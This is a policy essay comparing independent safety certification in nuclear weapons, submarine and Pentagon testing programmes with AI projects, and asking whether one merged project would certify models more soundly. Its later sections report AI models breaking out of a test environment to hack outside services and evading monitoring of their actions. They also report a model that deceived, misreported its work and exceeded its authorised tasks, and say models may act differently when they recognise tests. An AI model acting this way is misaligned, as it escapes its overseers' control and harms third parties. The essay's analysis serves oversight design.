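| Record of earlier designs | More than 1,000 full-scale tests | Many tests and incidents, but only for models less capable than the next one |
| Pace of change | Old designs that age slowly | New models every few months |
| Theory of failure | Established physics with known gaps | None that experts agree on |
| Running the finished system | Forbidden by policy | Possible millions of times |
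| Reaction to being tested | None | Some models recognise tests and may behave differently |
| Main worry in the yearly review | The weapon won't work | The model will cause harm |

Developers can run a finished AI model a million times, an advantage that weapons designers don't have with a warhead. But this advantage depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, and a model, unlike a warhead, may be able to tell when it is being tested.

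Margins and uncertainties could be calculated for AI, but the result might mean little. Suppose a safety case requires a monitoring system to catch 90% of a model's attempts at sabotage, and it catches 98% in tests. The margin is 8 percentage points. If the only uncertainty is a sampling error of 2 points, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is a comfortable 4. If the system might do 15 points worse when the model doesn't think it's being tested, the uncertainty is 17 points and the ratio is just under 0.5. Nobody has good data for choosing 15 instead of 5 or 50. The weapons laboratories also have to guess, but they can check their guesses against records of real explosions.

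The calculation would also go out of date quickly. A weapons laboratory can spend 14 months on a review because its warheads will be nearly the same at the end. An AI project on that schedule would have trained several successors to a model before it finished assessing that model. Like the laboratories, the project could be cautious about changes and treat a model as already assessed only if it was very close to an earlier, assessed version. But the project's purpose would be to build more capable models, so most of the important ones would differ too much to count as already assessed.

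In 2009 the National Academies found that the laboratories were applying the nuclear method mainly to whether weapons would work, and recommended borrowing methods from the study of reactor accidents to deal with safety and security. An AI project that used the ratio *M*/*U* to judge whether a model is safe would be applying it where the laboratories had made the least progress.

The signers also have different incentives. A warhead is already in service when the review begins, so nobody has to wait for a laboratory director's signature before using it. If the director reports a fault that doesn't require a nuclear test, the usual result is a repair programme, and his laboratory gets the work. If the director of an AI project reported a fault, she would delay a new model that the government was waiting for. The weapons laboratories' record of reporting ordinary faults therefore can't show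 that an AI project director would report them too. A call for nuclear testing would be a better comparison, but no laboratory director is known to have made one.

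## Which arrangements have kept certifiers independent inside state programmes?

The laboratory directors who write the annual letters judge weapons that their own staff designed. Two other American military programmes separate the judges from the builders more clearly. Under the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, engineers who are not responsible for a submarine's schedule can keep it in port. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office can criticise any major weapon but has much less power to stop one.

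### Why the Navy created SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving tests 220 miles off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. NAVSEA, the naval command responsible for building and maintaining ships, describes a series of malfunctions that probably included a burst seawater pipe in the engine room. The official inquiry thought that the flooding led to a reactor shutdown, and that ice then blocked the compressed air needed to empty the ballast tanks and raise the submarine. Some later analysts doubt that any pipe burst before the hull collapsed.

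In 1962 the shipyard had checked 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found that about 14% were below standard. At that rate, about 400 of the submarine's joints may have been weak. Managers did not check the rest, apparently because doing so would have delayed the submarine's return to sea.

The Navy started SUBSAFE that December. Sullivan, then the official in charge of its technical requirements, explained it to a House committee in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. It does not cover whether the torpedoes work. This narrow remit gives inspectors a definite list of parts to check.

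### Who builds, who decides and who audits

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among people with different jobs:

- The **programme manager** builds or repairs the submarine and answers for its cost and schedule.
- The **technical authority** sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow an exception. The manager can choose only among options that this engineer has accepted.
- The **safety and quality office** audits the evidence and checks that everyone has followed the rules.

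Suppose a valve arrives without proof of what metal it contains. The manager can replace it or ask the technical authority to accept some other proof, but can't decide that it is probably fine. The auditors later check the records of the decision. All of these people work for the Navy, which wants the submarine at sea. Their independence comes from having different duties and superiors.

The design, materials, fabrication and testing all need certification. For each, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a fact that somebody else can verify, such as a measurement. Sullivan testified that without such evidence there is no basis for certification, however well someone did the work. Certification must also be maintained, so a repair crew that opens a certified system must document the work and restore the evidence before the submarine dives again.

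An AI project could copy the division of jobs fairly easily. The evidence rule would be harder to copy, because nobody knows which measurements would show that a model won't misbehave outside its tests, whereas engineers know how strong a pipe joint must be.

### How good is the record?

The United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. According to Sullivan, it had since lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, because the Navy had postponed the full safety work to shorten its stay in the shipyard. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea. However, why Scorpion sank is still disputed, and Sullivan thought SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

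The old loss rate, which implies that the Navy would have lost 21 more submarines by now, is a poor baseline because it includes the primitive boats of the 1920s. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines: one after a fire, one after a collision, and Thresher. If only Thresher counts as the kind of accident SUBSAFE targets, the rate was one in 18 years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected 3.5 such losses in the 63 years since, and the chance of having none, as it did, would be 3%. SUBSAFE therefore probably helped, although designs and training improved too.

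An accident tested the result in January 2005, when the certified submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the inner hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

The programme has also had failures. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that years of success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy created the separate safety office only in 1985, 22 years after Thresher sank. A worse problem came to light in 2017. According to the US Justice Department, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma had spent three decades falsifying strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. Audits of the paperwork missed the fraud because the records looked right. An auditor of AI models would likewise need to rerun some of the tests, not just read the results.

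### What the Pentagon's test office can do

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the Senate voted for it by 91 to 5. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees trace the vote to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing checks whether a weapon would be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications.

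The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms them. The director reports directly to the defence secretary and also reports to Congress. A major programme can't begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan in writing, or move to full-rate production until the testing is finished and the director has reported on it.

The director can hold up a weapon by rejecting an inadequate test plan, but the law doesn't require the report to be favourable. Once the tests are over, the secretary can buy a weapon that the director has called ineffective, so the office's influence depends on whether anyone acts on its reports. Test results rarely stop a programme after a lot of money has been spent on it, but in 1985 Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, cancelled the Sergeant York because of poor results in operational tests, although the army had spent about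 $1.8 billion on it.

The F-35 fighter programme complied with the production rule but defeated its purpose. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after operational testing had ended. By then the manufacturer had delivered about a thousand aircraft, all under "low-rate" production. An AI project with a rule about "full deployment" could similarly run thousands of copies of a model as a trial.

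### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to be reorganised. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant and "non-statutory" functions for slowing the delivery of weapons. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that he cut the office's staff from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. He also ended its contractor support.

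GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate the workload roughly. The civilian counts below are sums of its unit totals. The lawmakers' letter gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts, but the same figure of 30 for those that remained.

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
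| Programmes per post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The office shortened its list by a third but still had more work per person. (The last two columns are approximate because the list total is for the 2025 fiscal year.) GAO found that staff took on more than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The lawmakers also quote GAO's findings that staff had no access for about two months to test data that a contractor had managed, that they had too little secure workspace for classified programmes, and that the office lost its senior civilians, whose rank had put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders they were checking.

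Congress asked for a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, but Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) found that the office had still not sent one in May. By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

None of this shows that the cuts have let a dangerous weapon reach troops. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that it might weaken second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services still run their own tests. GAO's main warning was about "undocumented shortfalls", which are hard to count.

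The law protected the director's position better than it protected the staff. Hegseth could remove most of the staff without changing any of the office's statutory duties. Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the secretary's own department works out the amount.

### Seven safety features for an AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised AI project, based partly on interviews with experts:

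1. reporting rules, with channels for emergencies and dissent;
2. procedures for pausing;
3. a board with binding authority;
4. internal audit and a separate team to monitor risk;
5. a geopolitics division to track rivals and plan for crises;
6. a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements;
7. limits on how far AI systems may carry out the project's research.

The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes is the most ambitious of these. She takes its membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five expert members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must answer its recommendations but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board the power to forbid actions such as training a larger model.

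The board would vote before training, after the first stage of training, before the project's own staff use the model, and before the model gets new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority. She doesn't say how large, but suppose the board has five members, each with a 30% chance of wrongly voting for an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A simple majority would approve the model 16% of the time. Requiring four votes would cut that to 3%, but it would also block more safe models. If each member votes for a safe model 90% of the time, the board would reject 8% of them instead of 1%. In practice the members would all read the same safety case and might all miss the same flaw, so the real benefit would be smaller.

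The risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and have no say in whether to proceed. Measuring a risk and accepting it, which the first section distinguished, would then be jobs for different people. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but didn't recommend separate staff, because the two groups might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify full separation, with frequent meetings to share information.

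She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. The employee would contact one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. A written justification might be due within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff and ultimately the board. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production lines stop the line. However, a spy could use this power to sabotage the project by slowing it down. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead request a pause, but this might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours.

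She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, because it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone knows how to write a convincing safety case for it. The board would then have to hold up the project for months, perhaps while a president believed a rival was catching up.

### What the White House accord asks for

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September is far less demanding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits each company to four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

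Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor is asked to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass that test. The board committee must ensure that any problems are fixed, but the auditor has no power to hold back a model.

In a separate pledge earlier in September, Amodei committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for them. Outsiders have usually tested a model just before its public release, which is too late to catch harm during development or internal use. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it sells this kind of evaluation, but the point about timing is sound.

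### What the companies have done since

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't block what they publish. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

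OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo's access is "scoped", or limited to what the work needs, but Apollo may explain those limits publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

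CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If the remaining staff are afraid to talk, an evaluator working on site may learn little more than one outside.

These evaluators are more like the Pentagon's test office than SUBSAFE's technical authority. They can report a problem, but nothing in the published terms lets them stop a model. Their influence comes mostly from publishing their findings, which a secret state project would probably forbid.

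### Matching the arrangement to the pressure

Each arrangement counters some pressures better than others:

| Pressure | Arrangement | Precedent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deadlines | Thresholds fixed in advance | Two months of safety data for Covid vaccines | Someone waives or lowers the threshold |
| Sunk costs | Separate funding for the certifier | The Pentagon's test office | Leaders cut the budget |
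| Leaders' reputations | Fixed terms for the certifier | Commissioners of the reactor regulator | Leaders dismiss the certifier anyway |
| Attachment to the mission | An agency with no duty to promote the technology | The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission | The agency hires people with the same outlook |
| Security urgency | Direct reports to the legislature | The annual letters on nuclear weapons | Legislators share the fear |

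The pairings are inferences from a few cases, and nobody has compared the arrangements in a controlled way. Some arrangements are only partial remedies. Separate funding lets a certifier keep her salary and staff if the project fails, but the director will still be reluctant to write off $10 billion. A fixed term lets a certifier contradict a minister without losing her job. It doesn't reduce her wish to defend a model she approved last year, so it helps more if someone else judges the next version.

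Having certifiers report to a legislature is probably the arrangement least suited to this kind of project. Legislators have no personal stake in the schedule and can ask whether a rival is as close as the project claims, but most of what they know about the rival comes from the same intelligence agencies the project relies on. A direct report still gives them the risk estimate before pressure to hurry has changed it.

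### Secrecy, waivers and replacement

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can act as certifiers. A reviewer of a classified project needs a security clearance as well as rare technical skill, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project itself may have recruited most of the people from the AI companies. The remaining experts might hope to work on it. Secrecy can also hide the standard a model had to pass, and outsiders who don't know the standard can't spot a premature certification. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing new AI models, which was still confidential.

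Whether a waiver undermines a safety rule can depend on who grants it. SUBSAFE allows exceptions, but the technical authority has to approve them. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, by contrast, exists to remove obstacles to speed. A project can also avoid a rule without a waiver by choosing a category the rule doesn't cover. The Pentagon has a fast route for developing weapons, and by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route were on the test office's oversight list. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using the route to avoid operational tests. An AI project could avoid tests in a similar way by calling a new model an update to one that had already passed.

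Officials who appoint certifiers can often replace them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that this was illegal but did not reinstate them, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. In June he removed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the nuclear regulator. Hanson said he had received no reason, although the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for her AI project and cites the nuclear regulator as a model for the project's board.

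Replacing even a minority of the board could be enough. In the five-member example, suppose a president fills two seats with people who always vote to proceed. An unsafe model then needs only two of the other three votes, and its chance of approval rises from 3% to 22%. Staggered terms would slow this down. If one seat came up each year and the president respected the terms, filling two would take at least a year.

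Congress would also have to decide what happens when seats on the board are empty. A submarine without a certificate stays in port, so nobody gains by leaving the certifier's post vacant. If the AI project needed four yes votes to proceed and only three members were in office, it would have to wait. But if the law let the project go ahead whenever the board failed to vote within 30 days, a president who wanted to speed it up could stop appointing members.

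## Is the pressure weaker in one project than among several?

A president can weaken a single project's safety board by leaving seats empty, but competition between companies might still do more harm. The case for merging the companies has four steps:

1. Competition makes companies approve models too early.
2. A merger would end that competition.
3. Nothing equally strong would take its place.
4. A merged project's safety declarations would therefore be sounder.

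If the first three claims are true, the last one follows. All three seem partly true, so the answer depends on how much of each is true.

### Does competition make companies approve models early?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in testing o3 found the process less thorough, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

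Testers would have to work 26 times as fast to find as much in one week as in 26. Automated tests and two years of practice might explain some of the cut in testing time, but probably not all of it. But the claim about OpenAI's motive comes from unnamed people, and we can't tell from two models how much of the change was due to competition. A short test also doesn't make a declaration premature unless the company had promised a longer one.

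Anthropic has been more open about the effect of competition. It used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. If careful developers paused alone, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now commits itself to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one:

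- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** There is strong evidence that all the other developers of such models can make that argument. Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

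Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This explanation fits the policy, since both commitments depend on what competitors do, though companies may find it convenient to blame their competitors.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. An insider who pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

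The new policy affects the risk Anthropic will accept more than the risk it reports. Anthropic must disclose in its published risk reports when a model is very dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as bad. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate trust that helps to choose its directors must both approve. As written, the policy lets competition loosen Anthropic's standard without lowering its estimate of the danger. A model approved under a looser standard may be no safer than one certified prematurely, even though the approval isn't premature certification.

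### Why did OpenAI hold models back in 2026?

If competition always won, OpenAI would have kept going through the summer of 2026. Instead it held back models or training several times:

| When | What OpenAI held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| June to 9 July | The release of GPT-5.6 | A request from the White House |
| July and August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | A hack by its own agents, and worrying tests of a model called Astra |
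| 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | A research model that gained limited internet access |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these decisions brought great cost and delay to the company's research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. OpenAI accepted this delay even though its closest competitor, Anthropic, had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

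Outside pressure explains some of this. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that OpenAI agreed to the White House's request in June but objected to such reviews becoming the norm. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because the victims were outside the company.

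But OpenAI gave a second reason, based on its own tests. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework, and by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met it, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A standard written in advance seems to have helped here, as it did with the Covid vaccines.

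The law probably mattered less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its practices to Californian and European rules, and said some of those practices go beyond what the law requires. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is too little to explain weeks of lost training at a company of that size.

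OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the company's own judgment can stop a release, because nobody outside the company had used the model and no official is known to have asked for a delay. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

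Even this decision had other possible motives. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to offer them. The news also came three days after the company disclosed the September incident, when another failure would have been especially damaging.

Competition doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI paused advanced AI training for 11 days in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Nobody knows how long it would have paused if it had no competitors. During the pause, AI agents testing the company's defences found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and a longer pause might have revealed more flaws.

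### Would a merger end the competition?

In their Forethought analysis of a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that a merger would stop companies racing each other, but some of the racing might continue inside the project. For example, the project might have enough hardware for only one very large training run, which teams from three former companies all want. A team that reports a flaw in its own method may then lose the run to a team that has looked less hard for flaws. This race would probably be milder than one between companies, since the losing team would still have jobs and funding. The director could also reward staff for finding flaws in each other's work, as the weapons laboratories do to some extent.

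Hadshar and Davidson add that a government can reduce racing without merging companies into one project. It could require every company to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A careful company would then lose less by waiting, because its competitors would have to meet the same standard. They think such regulation is feasible, but admit that it is hard to do well in a young field. If it proved impossible, the case for a single project would be stronger.

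People who favour centralisation reasonably reply that a single project would have one set of thresholds for pausing, so a careful team would not pause while a careless one carried on. Fewer parties would also have to agree to stop. If each of five companies had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, all five would agree only 33% of the time, so a single project with a 50% chance of pausing would be more likely to stop. Testers might also be more willing to report a bad result if doing so would not give another company the lead.

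The 33% figure is probably too low, because companies influence one another. Anthropic's policy, for example, would require it to match strong precautions if every other company adopted them. A company can also stop on its own, as OpenAI did in August, whereas everyone in a single project might have to wait for the same minister to decide. And if the project's threshold is too lax, there is no stricter company to make that obvious.

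### What would take its place?

Competition also encourages some safety work that a merger could end. Hadshar and Davidson list three examples: companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a much better precaution at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do as well, although it doesn't have to delay a model. A single project would have no domestic competitor to copy.

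Outside testing can make a safety declaration less convincing. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". One of its tests tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations. Both results could be correct, since the tests were different, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's would have had too favourable a view of Astra's safety.

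In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

None of these testers competes with OpenAI, so a state project could give them access too. Hadshar and Davidson worry that safeguards in a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", which would make them easier to abandon. They mainly mean checks on the project's power, but the same problem applies to tests that delay its models. A secret project would also find it harder to admit a foreign government's testers.

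The merger could either weaken or strengthen fear of a foreign rival. While companies compete, the leading one can't use all of America's lead over China for testing, because a domestic competitor may be only weeks behind. A single project could test for several months and still be ahead. But the lead helps only if the government is willing to give up part of it, which may be harder if the project was founded to beat China. Testers would get less time from a government that gave up one month of a ten-month lead than from one that gave up three months of a six-month lead.

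If bureaucracy slowed the single project down, some supporters would count that as an advantage because testers would have more time between models. But if the foreign rival did not slow down too, the lead would shrink and officials would have more reason to hurry.

A national project would also change the government's own role. In June the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, over national security concerns, and eased the restrictions only weeks later. So a government can hold back a model without owning the company that made it. But the officials were restricting someone else's product, and in a national project they would have promised the launch themselves. They were also worried that foreign militaries or spies could exploit the software flaws that such models find. That is mainly a reason to delay a public release, and might not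 delay a model that only the government would use.

### Three settings compared

The table compares several regulated companies with a national project and an international one. The entries are inferences from the precedents and arguments above, and nobody has measured them.

| Pressure or check | Several regulated companies | National project with a foreign rival | International project with no serious rival |
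|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial racing | Present, but weaker if one rule binds everyone | Gone, although private owners may still want profits | Gone, although member countries may want a return on their shares |
| Security urgency | Reaches companies mostly through the government | Strong, and may be the reason the project exists | Weak unless a rival appears |
| Political deadlines | Usually weak | Strong | Members have to agree on them |
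| Sunk costs | Limited by what investors will pay | Large, with public money | Large, and a treaty may make leaving expensive |
| Mission and reputation | Spread over several leaders | Concentrated in one leadership | Shared by several governments |
| Where dissenters can go | Other companies | Nowhere comparable at home | Possibly nowhere comparable anywhere |
| Who can check the evidence | Regulators, evaluators and competitors | A few people with security clearances | Experts from the member governments |

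The international project would probably have the least reason to hurry. Under the two-thirds rule in Forethought's draft treaty, one president's wish to meet a deadline would not be enough to get a model deployed. But the members would all depend on the project for their evidence, so they could all believe the same faulty safety case.

This advantage also depends on having no serious rival. If China stayed out and could build comparable models, the project would face much the same urgency as a national one. If China joined, the members would have to trust each other with the technology they had been racing to control.

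Ranking the other two settings is harder, partly because it is unclear whether a regulator could refuse a model. The White House has held up individual models, but no US law requires approval before training or release. It is also unclear how much a merger would increase the fear of falling behind. In the invented example from the second section, tripling the signer's estimate of that danger cancelled the whole benefit of removing commercial pressure.

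A national project would probably make sounder safety declarations than competing companies if regulation is weak and the rival is far behind. The companies would probably do better if a regulator can refuse approval and the rival is close. In the remaining combinations, either could do better. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them, and that seems right for safety declarations too. They tentatively prefer several projects, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, which is a separate issue.

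A merger might still reduce the number of dangerous approvals even if each declaration became less trustworthy. Suppose five companies each approve two major models a year, and one approval in 50 is unsound, which makes one unsound approval every five years. A single project that approved two models a year could be wrong one time in ten without producing more unsound approvals than that. But this works only if the project approves fewer models. If it had to sign a declaration for every new internal use, it might sign as many as the five companies did, and a larger share would be unsound.
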